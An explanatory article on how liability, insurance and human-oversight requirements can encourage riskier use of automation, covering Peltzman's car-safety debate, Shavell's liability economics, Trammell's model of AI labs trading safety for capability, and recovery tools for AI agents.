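# Liability, Insurance and Oversight as Licences for Riskier Automation

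## What it means for accountability to act as a licence

Accountability mechanisms for automated systems determine who answers or pays when a machine does harm, or who checks the machine while it runs. The three in wide use are liability, insurance and oversight assurances. Lawmakers and companies adopt them to make self-driving cars, diagnostic software, trading programs and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending payments) safer. They can also make people more willing to use such systems, or less inclined to watch them. A licence effect is an increase in the use or riskiness of automation caused by an accountability mechanism. Economists, psychologists, lawyers and engineers disagree about how often this happens and whether it ever causes more harm than the mechanism prevents.

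### The mechanisms and the terms

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. For example, a driver who reverses into a parked car owes its owner for the repair. Under strict liability, a person pays for harm they cause even if they were careful, whereas under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* gives blasting with dynamite as an example of strict liability and ordinary driving as an example of negligence.

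The choice of liability rule affects two decisions. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject, Shavell (2005) distinguishes care, the effort spent on making each use safe, from the level of activity, or how often someone does the thing at all. For automation, the level of activity is adoption, meaning how many people or firms use a system and for how much of what they do. Suppose a delivery firm spends $2 on care for each drone flight, as much as the law demands, and flights flown that carefully still cause $1 of harm on average. A flight costs the firm $2 under negligence, because a careful operator isn't liable for the remaining accidents, and $3 under strict liability. A flight worth $2.50 to the firm therefore goes ahead under negligence but not under strict liability, though the firm is equally careful under both. Shavell concludes that negligence leads to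 too much of the activity even when it secures the right amount of care.

Insurance moves a loss to someone else for a fee, as when a motorist pays a yearly premium and the insurer pays for damage to the car. It creates moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term arose in the insurance trade in the nineteenth century. Morris, Maddalon and Miner, three NASA engineers, apply it to automation in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*. Their everyday example is a car policy without a deductible (the share of each claim that the policyholder pays), which leaves the driver little reason to avoid backing into poles. How much insurance reduces care depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell shows that if the insurer can observe care and set the premium by it, a fully insured person still has reason to take the right amount. If the insurer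 cannot observe care, the usual answer is partial cover, which leaves some of the loss with the policyholder.

An oversight assurance is a promise that a person, auditor or safety team watches an automated system and can step in. Examples of such overseers are the attendant at a supermarket self-checkout and the safety driver in a self-driving test car.

Two further ideas, risk compensation and risk homeostasis, come from injury research and psychology. Risk compensation is taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer or made it seem safer. In a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described it as the hypothesis that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. It differs from moral hazard in who bears the loss, since a motorist who speeds because the car has airbags still suffers any injuries from a crash. Risk homeostasis is the stronger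 idea that people act to keep the risk they perceive at a preferred level. Compensation can be partial, so signs of it do not prove that a safety measure has failed, and treating them as proof causes much confusion.

Moral licensing is when people behave less well because they did something good earlier. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral self-licensing*, reviewed the research and left open which of two processes explains it. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* describes both. In the "credits" process, good deeds work like bank deposits that a person draws on to offset a later act they still regard as wrong. In the "credentials" process, the good deed makes the later act no longer seem wrong.

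### Five routes to a licence effect

In the most familiar case, accountability permits riskier automation because the user no longer pays for losses. The carmaker BYD, for example, guarantees to pay for damage done by its automated parking. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that providers of AI agents often disclaim responsibility for losses caused by an agent's mistakes, so firms using the agents keep a human sign-off in the workflow to ensure that somebody remains accountable. They consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the sum of the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. Insurance replaces an open-ended loss with a known price, which allows some uses that failed this test to pass it. But even an accurate premium only transfers the loss. Xu and colleagues state that preventing it requires something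 else, such as a review or a block before the agent does anything irreversible.

A mechanism can also make a system seem safer, and people may then relax even though the loss would still fall on them. Morris and colleagues treat this as a second type of moral hazard, in which people shift risk onto the machine, though it is closer to what injury researchers call risk compensation. They imagine a pedestrian who steps out in front of self-driving cars because the cars are programmed to stop. They also discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. American accident investigators partly blamed "automation complacency" for the driver's inattention. Morris and colleagues suggest instead that the driver had come to feel insured against loss because the car rarely needed help. One crash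 is not enough to show which explanation is right, and they call their own speculative. People who have never tested a system could relax in a similar way if they take a guarantee or a promise of supervision as a sign of quality.

A fully insured firm may still fear bad publicity, but it will fear it less if someone else is likely to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. Her title compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which is built to absorb the force of a crash, because the operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control over what the machine did. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the same danger, that responsibility shifts from designers and organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats. If a firm expects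 this to happen, appointing an overseer gives it less to fear from releasing a doubtful system, whether or not the overseer can catch the system's errors.

Accountability may also act as a licence through conscience or reputation. A manager who has paid for an audit may feel, or look, responsible enough to skip the next check, an effect known as moral licensing. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments and found the effect when other people were watching the participants. When nobody was watching, the evidence pointed against any effect after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This suggests that a published safety commitment is more likely to cause moral licensing than a private one. However, the experiments tested individuals, and company decisions involve many people, so the finding may not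 apply to companies.

The last route needs no change in anyone's attitude, because the law permits the activity only if the mechanism is in place. Many countries require drivers to have insurance. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a condition for systems it classes as high-risk. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the Act, Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present, and Article 26 tells the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The EU has postponed these duties for the large group of uses listed in Annex III, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

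Whether a rule like this increases adoption depends on what would have happened without it. The oversight requirement makes adoption possible if the alternative was a ban, but it adds a burden and should reduce use if the alternative was no regulation.

### Why more adoption is not by itself more harm

The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), written about tobacco, treats total harm as the harm per use times the amount each user uses times the number of users. These factors affect one another, since a product that seems less dangerous may attract more users. A measure can therefore raise use and still reduce total harm. The Institute of Medicine cites car safety as a success of this kind, because research generally found that drivers of safer cars speed more but deaths and injuries still fall.

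*Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* shows that if a product is X per cent less dangerous, use must rise by a factor of 100/(100 − X) before total harm returns to its original level. If it is 90 per cent less dangerous, that means ten times as many users.

Automation usually replaces something that was itself risky, and the accounting has to include that. Take a fixed number of trips, of which N0 are automated before an accountability mechanism arrives and N1 afterwards. Let a0 and a1 be the accident rates of automated trips before and after, and let m be the rate for manual trips, which stays the same. Then:

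Change in accidents = (N1 − N0)(a1 − m) + N0(a1 − a0)

The term (N1 − N0)(a1 − m) covers trips that switch from manual to automated. It is negative, which is a gain, as long as automated trips remain safer than manual ones. The term N0(a1 − a0) covers trips that were already automated, and it is a loss if people now watch the system less.

Suppose people make 1,000,000 trips and the mechanism raises the automated ones from 200,000 to 600,000. Manual trips have 5 accidents per 100,000, and automated trips had 3.

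| Case | Accidents on automated trips | Accidents on manual trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| After, automated rate still 3 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| After, automated rate 4 | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| After, automated rate 4.5 | 27 | 20 | 47 |

If the automated rate rises to 4, each automated trip becomes a third more dangerous, but total accidents still fall from 46 to 44. At a rate of 4.5, they rise to 47. The break-even rate is about 4.33, well below the manual rate of 5, so total accidents can increase even while the machine remains safer than the human driver.

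This calculation assumes that people would have made the same trips anyway. An extra trip replaces no manual risk, so it adds its whole risk to the total. At a rate of 4 accidents per 100,000 trips, only 50,000 extra trips would add two accidents and wipe out the gain. The tobacco break-even rule treats every additional user as adding risk without replacing any, so it cannot simply be carried over to cars or software that replace human work. The calculation also counts every accident as equally bad, so it is not enough where automation makes accidents rarer but larger, or moves them from users to bystanders.

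### What would count as evidence

To show a licence effect and tell whether it does net damage, researchers need a comparison group and measures of use, care per use, and total harm. Few studies have all four.

The comparison group matters because people choose their protection. A firm that plans to give an AI agent access to its payment system has more reason to buy cover than one that uses it to draft memos, so insured firms could have more accidents even if insurance did not change how anyone behaved. *A Fine Is A Price* reports a cleaner comparison of ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six began to fine parents who collected their children late and four did not, and lateness rose at the six. This is good evidence that a penalty can increase the behaviour it was meant to reduce, though it concerns lateness rather than danger.

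*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a computer simulation of 300 firms to compare a market with AI insurance to an otherwise identical one without it. Adoption reached 84.38 per cent with insurance and 74.97 per cent without. The simulation cannot show whether insured firms grow careless, because it holds moral hazard constant.

Care per use is the hardest of the four to measure. A rising accident rate is a poor substitute, since a system that spreads from motorways to city streets will crash more often even if its users are as watchful as before. It is better to observe the behaviour directly, as Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) did during the COVID-19 pandemic in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*. Masked and unmasked experimenters asked more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris for directions and recorded how close each one came.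 People stood roughly 1 to 4 centimetres closer to a masked stranger. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 participants, the distance shrank by 12 to 18 per cent, though participants who did not think the mask lowered their risk showed no clear change. Aranguren and colleagues then modelled contagion using assumptions unfavourable to masks, namely that a mask only halves the risk and that people come 15 centimetres closer because of it. The benefit of the mask still outweighed the harm from the lost distance. The study did not test whether masks lead people to meet more often, which is the counterpart of adoption.

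### Four views

People who write about accountability and automation tend to start from one of four positions, which are not all incompatible.

- Protection invites risk: people spend part of any added safety on riskier behaviour, and the economist Sam Peltzman, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, expects some such offset from every regulation, though he has no quarrel with wearing seat belts.
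- Accountability restrains risk: those who must pay for the harm they cause take more care and, under strict liability, also hold back from uses that are not worth their danger, an argument that goes back to Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*.
- Faster adoption is a benefit: fear of ruinous losses keeps firms from using valuable tools, so a mechanism that removes the fear does good by increasing use, as Yuan and colleagues argue for insurance.
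- Human oversight gives cover to faulty systems: the overseer's presence can create an illusion of control, a danger that *Keeping an Eye on AI* acknowledges, and so help a system into use with its faults intact.

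## The view that protection invites risk

People gain something by driving fast, trading on thin margins or leaving software unsupervised, and they hold back because a mistake would hurt them. Anything that makes mistakes rarer or less painful gives them less reason to hold back. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an economics textbook, repeats a thought experiment by the economist Armen Alchian, who proposed fitting every steering wheel with a spear pointing at the driver's heart and predicted far less tailgating. Hardly anyone disputes that prediction, but there is a debate, which began with cars, about how much caution an ordinary safety measure removes.

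### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

From the mid-1960s the US government required carmakers to fit new cars with safety equipment. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a sympathetic account of Peltzman's work, lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windscreen that resists penetration, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such equipment. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman argued that some buyers would have paid for safer cars without a law, so not all the equipment was due to the law. He also argued that the studies did not account for the possibility that drivers might drive a safer car differently.

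Peltzman described the typical driver as choosing between safety and "driving intensity", his term for things such as speed and thrills. In *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, Keeler (1993) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber and credits Peltzman with thinking it through more fully.

A simple model from LibreTexts shows how drivers could use up the whole benefit of a safer car. Let r be the probability of an accident and S the safety of the car. Driving intensity is S × r, so a driver can drive more intensely by accepting more risk or, at the same risk, by having a safer car. Suppose the driver's satisfaction is (1 − r) × S × r. This is greatest at r = 1/2 whatever the value of S, because S only scales the expression. If S doubles, an engineer who expects unchanged driving predicts that the risk will fall from 50 to 25 per cent. The driver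 doubles the intensity instead, and the risk stays at 50 per cent. (LibreTexts chose unrealistically high risks to make its graphs readable.) Other preferences would give a smaller offset, so the theory alone is not enough to establish how large the effect is on real roads.

To find out, Peltzman used published death rates. He told the Chicago Booth Review that he had asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, and that the assistant found no benefit when he compared the estimate with the actual rate. Peltzman wrote in 1975 that his most certain result was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Trends over time suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants, while more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. If so, the rules shifted some of the risk from people inside cars to people outside them. Peltzman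 acknowledged that his cross-section data, which compare different places at one time, did not show this pattern.

Peltzman inferred the change in drivers' behaviour, rather than observing it directly, from the lives that the equipment should have saved but apparently had not. The book version of the study, in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), is more guarded, describing the evidence in its summary as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

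Critics soon attacked Peltzman's statistics. Joksch and Peltzman (1976) debated them in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published in a journal of accident research. Joksch objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and omitted important ones. He reconstructed the equations for trends over time and found them too unstable to predict anything, which undermined Peltzman's estimate of how many deaths would have occurred without regulation. He also found that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their accident record.

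Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that Peltzman had ignored contrary data and that the death rates combined too many kinds of accident. He adjusted the model for the separate involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed measures he considered distorting. The revised model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths, and Robertson found no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars.

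Part of Robertson's case rested on studies showing that seat belts save people in crashes. Maheshri and Winston (2026) explain in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* why such studies cannot settle the question. A researcher who looks only at crashes cannot tell whether belted drivers have more of them. In crash tests, belts reduce the risk of death by 45 per cent, but a test fixes the speed and the weather, whereas a driver who feels safer may set out in a snowstorm. Careful people are also more likely to wear belts, which creates a bias in the other direction. Maheshri and Winston prefer totals for whole areas, which include the drivers who didn't crash, but only where a policy varied in a way that resembles an experiment. Peltzman used totals, but the federal standards applied to the whole country, so he had no unregulated group for comparison.

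Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He maintains that his critics accept the theory and question only the size of the response. This fairly describes Crandall and Graham, whose *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting behaviour but concluded that the engineering benefits "swamp" it. Robertson, however, also rejected the theory of driver behaviour. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on whether drugs that prevent HIV infection encourage riskier sex, calls Peltzman's results "proven to be erroneous". The evidence so far does not justify Peltzman's claim of a complete offset or the belief that drivers never respond.

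Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, provides a scale for measuring these disagreements:

Actual safety gain = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody changes behaviour

If f is 0, people have not responded. If it is −1, they have cancelled the whole gain, as Peltzman claimed, and below −1 the measure does harm. Evans placed 24 comparisons from road traffic on this scale and found cases all along it. He noticed that drivers tend to respond to changes they can feel at the wheel, such as better brakes or tyres. He knew of no measurable response to changes they cannot notice, such as beams inside the doors, and saw little response to equipment that softens crashes without preventing them. Belts, padded panels and energy-absorbing steering columns are equipment of this last kind, so drivers are unlikely to cancel their whole benefit.

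Evans also doubted that motorists weigh time against danger as carefully as the theory supposes. He cited an August survey in Kuwait in which 30 per cent of car occupants were driving around with no particular destination, to keep cool. He conceded that an employer who pays a driver by the hour can easily put a value on time. The theory should therefore fit firms better than it fits motorists.

### Insurance when the insurer cannot observe care

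Suppose a firm runs an automated system and spends x on care, such as testing and supervision. The probability of an accident is e^(−x), which means that each extra unit of spending cuts the probability by about 63 per cent. An accident costs 20. Without insurance, the firm's expected cost is:

x + 20e^(−x)

At the margin, a unit of care costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by 20e^(−x). The firm keeps spending until the two are equal, which happens when e^(−x) = 1/20. It therefore accepts an accident risk of 5 per cent and spends ln 20, or about 3.00, on care. Its expected loss is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so its total cost is about 4.00.

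Now let an insurer pay a share s of any loss. The insurer cannot observe care, so the premium doesn't depend on it, and the firm minimises:

x + (1 − s) × 20e^(−x) + premium

The premium is the same whatever the firm spends on care, so it drops out of the decision. The firm now stops when (1 − s) × 20e^(−x) = 1, which gives:

Accident probability = 1 / (20(1 − s))

With 75 per cent cover, the firm bears only 5 of the 20. It therefore cuts its spending on care to ln 5, or about 1.61, and lets the accident risk quadruple to 1/5, or 20 per cent.

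A fair premium equals what the insurer expects to pay out, here 0.75 × 20 × 0.20 = 3. The firm's total cost is then about 5.61, made up of 1.61 for care, 1 for its own share of the losses and 3 for the premium. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of cover.

| Share of loss covered | Spending on care | Accident risk | Fair premium | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 5% | 0 | 4.00 |
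| 50% | 2.30 | 10% | 1 | 4.30 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 20% | 3 | 5.61 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 50% | 9 | 10.69 |

At 95 per cent cover the firm would spend nothing on care and an accident would be certain.

Insurance makes this firm worse off because the firm still pays for its accidents, through the premium, and now has more of them. It would promise the insurer to keep spending 3.00 on care, since the fair premium would then be only 0.75 and its total cost would return to 4.00. But the insurer has no way to check that promise. The problem disappears if the insurer can observe the firm's care and set the premium accordingly.

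A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about its average cost, would therefore refuse 75 per cent cover at a fair price. It would buy only if the premium were below about 1.39, less than half of what the insurer expects to pay. Such a firm takes out cover only when it is free, subsidised or underpriced. A risk-averse firm, which will pay extra to avoid a large loss, may buy at the fair price anyway, because the policy replaces a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 with a 20 per cent chance of losing 5, plus a fixed premium. A risk-averse firm might well prefer 50 per cent cover, which adds only about 0.3 to its average cost.

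Free cover does the most damage in this model because it both increases adoption and reduces care. For example, without insurance, a firm wouldn't go ahead with a use of automation that is worth 3.5 to it but would cost it 4.00. If someone else covers 75 per cent of the loss for free, the firm's cost falls to 2.61 and it goes ahead. The full cost, including the losses others now bear, is 5.61, so the use destroys more value than it creates.

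Free cover can take forms other than an insurance policy. Morris and colleagues point to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when governments rescued banks at potentially large cost to taxpayers, and see a similar hazard when the owner of an autonomous system does not accept full responsibility for its failures. If the law lets an owner leave losses with the people its machine injures, those people in effect insure the owner for free. A manufacturer's guarantee can also work like free cover once a customer has bought the product, because the customer pays nothing extra for using the automation more often. But the manufacturer still pays for the losses, so it has a reason to make the product safer.

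### Trammell's model of a lab that spends safety on capability

Insurance changes who pays for an accident. The economist Philip Trammell asks what happens when someone makes the accident itself less likely. In his model an AI lab releases a system that either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or does no harm. People outside the lab first supply an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses a level of capability, C, which stands for how powerful the system is or how widely the lab deploys it. The probability of survival is:

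P = e^(−C/S)

Trammell sets the value of a catastrophe to the lab at zero. The value of survival is C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab therefore maximises P(C + k), which is e^(−C/S)(C + k). Differentiating with respect to C gives:

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

The exponential is never zero, so the expression reaches zero only when C + k = S. The lab's best choice is:

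C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the lab sets C at zero and survival is certain.

When k = 1 and safety work is S = 2, the lab chooses capability C = 1, and the probability of survival is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. Doubling outsiders' safety work to S = 4 would raise survival to 0.78 if the lab left capability at 1. But the lab raises capability to 3, and survival falls to e^(−3/4), or about 0.47. The lab is better off by its own standards, because its expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to 1.9. People who care more about survival, or less about capability, than the lab does are worse off.

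Trammell explains the result in terms of prices. Doubling S lets the lab have twice the capability at the same risk, which amounts to halving the price of capability, and people tend to buy more of what has become cheaper. How much more depends on k. Substituting the lab's choice into the survival formula gives P = e^(−(1 − k/S)). If k is zero, survival is always e^(−1), about 0.37, however much safety work outsiders do, so the offset is complete, as with the textbook driver. If k is positive, the lab has something to lose even without AI, which makes it cautious at low levels of safety. As S grows, the benefits of capability far exceed k, and the lab becomes less cautious. If k is negative, the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. It takes large risks even when S is low, and more safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell presumes that a positive k is more typical.

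He uses aeroplanes as an example. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and fewer would crash than do now.

### The cap on capability

The backfire depends on more capability always being worth having. Trammell considers this unrealistic, because more powerful systems cost more to build and at some point aren't worth the expense, even if perfectly safe. Suppose the lab has no use for capability above 3. The table compares this case with the original model, again with k = 1.

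| Safety work S | C without a cap | Survival | C with a cap of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

With the cap, the lab reaches its limit at S = 4. After that, it cannot respond to more safety work by raising capability, so survival rises to e^(−3/8), or about 0.69, at S = 8. Survival first falls and then recovers as safety work accumulates. Trammell thinks aviation followed this course. Better safety made flying common, which brought more crashes. Later improvements lowered the risk of each flight, because passengers had little left to gain from recklessness beyond a slightly cheaper ticket.

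In motor racing, by contrast, a little more speed can always win the race. The Fraser Institute quotes a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint had almost eliminated serious driver injuries, while accidents per race had risen. Compensation seems stronger in racing than in ordinary driving, and Trammell thinks the likely reason is that racers are further from the cap.

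He expects compensation to be only partial in most real cases, partly because people take time to notice that something has become safer and to act on it. His model also scores outcomes by survival alone, so the best row in the table is the one where safety work is so scarce that the lab releases nothing dangerous. The score leaves out any good the system might have done.

### When people misjudge the protection

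So far, the lab has known exactly how safe it is. Trammell also considers a lab that always believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 1 and no cap, it chooses C = 2S − 1. Survival is then 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.17 at S = 4. The error makes the lab more reckless at both levels, but doubling safety work still lowers survival only modestly.

The outcome is much worse if the lab's confidence grows faster than its safety. Suppose the lab mistakes 2 units of safety work for 4, and 4 units for 16. As its safety work doubles, it raises capability from 3 to 15, and survival falls from 0.22 to about 0.02. If the lab instead underestimates its progress, it compensates less.

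Evans describes a 1972 study in which cars hit 177 pedestrians over five years at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but even allowing for that, people were hit about twice as often there. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. This case is closer to an empty assurance than to Peltzman's seat belts, because the markings did not make the road physically safer.

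Trammell concludes that people who want to avert a catastrophe should prefer safety work whose benefits others underestimate, and work that makes modest systems safer without also making the most dangerous ones attractive. They could also press for rules that raise S while limiting C, or run tests that show a developer its system is riskier than it believed. A reader who commented on the model suggested correcting people who greatly overestimate what a safety project has achieved, because the project may otherwise have done net harm.

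### Whether there is any restraint to relax

Another reader questioned whether the model applied to AI. Safety work can backfire only if developers are holding back substantially because of danger, which the reader called "meaningful restraint". The reader did not think this was happening at the time and thought it might never happen. A developer already going at full speed has no caution to give up, so extra safety work is simply good. Such a developer is in the lower rows of the capped case in the table.

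Trammell largely agreed about the present. He had written that AI systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear of accidents was not greatly limiting what developers built. He expected this to change if developers came close to building systems that offered enormous benefits but also carried large risks. The reader accepted that this might happen, but thought the main danger then would be a single developer who underestimated the risk and went ahead alone. The reader thought much technical safety research helps prevent this by giving developers a shared understanding of the danger.

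A third commenter thought Trammell had misdescribed the disagreement between AI labs and safety researchers, and suggested that the two groups may want much the same things and differ mainly over how great the danger is. Trammell replied that this difference could change who chooses to work on safety without changing how a lab responds to that work, at least if the two sides' estimates of the danger differ by a constant proportion.

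The exchange leaves the size of the effect open, as Trammell says. Nobody has measured k for a real lab, or how far a lab's plans fall short of what it would do if safety were no concern. Trammell's calculation does refute the common assumption that rational people never fully offset a safety gain. The calculation covers a single developer, and he notes that compensation generally appears to be a greater worry in models where several compete.

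### Recovery tools for software agents

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents that act on someone's behalf. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to rent a flat. The agent pays a holding deposit and then contacts the letting agency's AI agent, which demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the excessive demand and stops the process, which protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and has no flat.

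Bhatia and Neuman want agents to be better at recovering from such failures. They propose that every digital permission to do something costly should carry instructions for undoing it, such as releasing money the agent has set aside. They also warn that good recovery could make developers careless. Before acting, an agent can estimate how likely the action is to match what the user wants, and ask for confirmation if the estimate is too low. Users dislike constant requests for confirmation and soon approve them without reading. If mistakes are easy to reverse, a developer may be tempted to lower the threshold and let the agent guess. The developer gets a smoother product, while others pay for the computing and infrastructure and bear the wider risks of constant reversals.

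The firm in the insurance example helps to show when this would be harmful. Suppose a recovery tool undoes three quarters of the damage, so that an error costs 5 instead of 20. The firm tolerates a 20 per cent error rate, just as it did with 75 per cent cover. The expected damage is 0.20 × 5 = 1, the same as without the tool, and the firm saves 1.39 on care. Tolerating more errors is then sensible, because each error does less damage. If the tool merely passes three quarters of the damage to other people, the expected damage is 0.20 × 20 = 4, and those people bear 3 of it. The error count would be the same in both cases, so one has to know what each reversal costs and who pays to tell them apart.

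Tools cannot undo all damage. They cannot recall an email that the wrong person has already read, or recover the deposit in the example of the flat. A developer who lowers a single confidence threshold for all actions would let through more of these mistakes along with the harmless ones. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the required confidence to depend above all on whether an action is reversible, and the user to decide when an irreversible loss is at stake.

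Bhatia and Neuman also propose that each reversal should permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. The penalty would restrain developers only if they lost customers or permissions because of a poor score. Bhatia and Neuman present the whole danger as a hypothesis and say they have not yet measured it in working multi-agent systems.

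## The view that accountability restrains risk

A firm that must pay for every accident its machines cause has a reason to prevent accidents, and to use the machines less where prevention costs too much. Economists call this deterrence, and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School developed much of the theory. Its defenders accept that people take less care when others bear the loss, so they propose making whoever runs the machine bear it.

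### How liability affects care and use

As in the delivery drone example, strict liability also limits how much a firm uses a machine, while negligence mainly governs care. Shavell's 1980 article gives the example of a motorist who goes for a drive on a whim. Under negligence, he pays nothing if he hits a pedestrian despite taking the required care.

The same idea can be put as an equation. Let x be the cost of care for each use, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm it does. The efficient level of care, x*, is the one that minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, a firm keeps adding uses until the benefit of one more equals:

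x* + p(x*)h

Under negligence, it continues until the benefit equals x* alone. The more harm a machine does in careful hands, the more negligence encourages overuse.

Negligence rules also don't cover care that courts cannot observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an automated system, it might be how often the operator looks at the monitor. Strict liability covers such lapses because the firm pays whether or not anyone can prove them.

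When a business causes harm, liability works through prices. Strictly liable taxi firms add the expected cost of injuring pedestrians to their fares, so people take fewer taxis. When the victims are the customers themselves, their beliefs about the danger can also matter. Diners who underestimate the risk of food poisoning eat out too often under negligence, but not under strict liability, because the price of a meal then includes the expected losses. By the same reasoning, a price that includes accident costs would restrain customers who trust a machine too much. However, this works only for losses that money can compensate, so people who underestimate the risk of death will still take too much of that risk.

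Pedestrians also affect the risk of accidents by how carefully and how far they walk. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can make both sides choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which side's activity is more important to limit. *Equilibria under negligence liability* objects that later writers who extended this model made claims about how the two sides would behave without formally proving them.

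Strict liability can also make the safer option more expensive when a machine replaces something more dangerous. Suppose again that automated trips cause 3 accidents per 100,000 and manual trips cause 5. If automated fleets are strictly liable while human drivers are liable only for negligence, the fleets pay for all 3 accidents and careful drivers pay for none of their 5. Strict liability is more likely to reduce total harm if it also covers the activity that the machine replaces.

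### What insurance does to the incentive

At the beginning of the nineteenth century, people would have thought liability insurance immoral, and the Soviet Union later banned it. Yet by 1990 insurers were making about 93 per cent of liability payments for accidents and similar harms in the United States, according to figures cited in Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*. The original worry was that insurance would remove liability's deterrent effect. Shavell's *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) showed that whether it does depends on what the insurer knows.

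In his later numerical example, a precaution costs $1,000 and reduces the probability of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 7 per cent. It is worth taking because it prevents $3,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can see whether a strictly liable firm has taken the precaution, a fair premium for full cover is $7,000 with it and $10,000 without it. The firm therefore takes the precaution, which is the efficient level of care, to save $3,000 in premiums, as it would to avoid $3,000 of expected liability if it were uninsured.

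If the insurer cannot see the precaution, the result depends on how much of the loss the firm bears. The table extends Shavell's example to other levels of cover, assuming the firm cares only about average cost.

| Cover | Firm's own loss in an accident | What the precaution saves the firm | Precaution taken? | Fair premium | Firm's average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $3,000 | Yes | $0 | $8,000 |
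| $60,000 | $40,000 | $1,200 | Yes | $4,200 | $8,000 |
| $80,000 | $20,000 | $600 | No | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | $0 | $0 | No | $10,000 | $10,000 |

With cover of up to about $66,700, the firm still has an incentive to take the precaution. A deductible or payout limit can therefore protect it from most of the loss without removing that incentive. Partial cover works this well only because the precaution is all or nothing. When a firm can vary how much care it takes, Shavell expects it to take some care but usually less than the efficient amount, as in the earlier model of an insurer that cannot observe care. Some firms also dislike risk so much that they would reject any policy that left them enough of the loss to keep them careful.

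Even so, if the firm can pay in full, he sees no case for banning insurance or making it compulsory. Victims receive full compensation, and the firm pays for its own carelessness through the premium.

Under a negligence rule, a firm could in principle buy insurance that let it be careless. In this example the policy would cost $10,000, while taking the precaution costs $1,000 and removes the liability. Shavell therefore expects firms to insure mainly against things they cannot fully control, such as a court's mistake or an employee's lapse.

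### When the firm cannot pay

A judgment-proof firm can lose no more than it owns. Under strict liability, if its assets are $20,000, the precaution in the example reduces its expected payments by only 3 per cent of $20,000, or $600, so it will not spend the $1,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a firm that takes enough care escapes liability entirely. Without the precaution, the firm expects to pay 10 per cent of $20,000, or $2,000, which it can avoid by spending $1,000. In this example, a firm takes the precaution under strict liability only if its assets exceed about $33,300, while under negligence it needs only $10,000.

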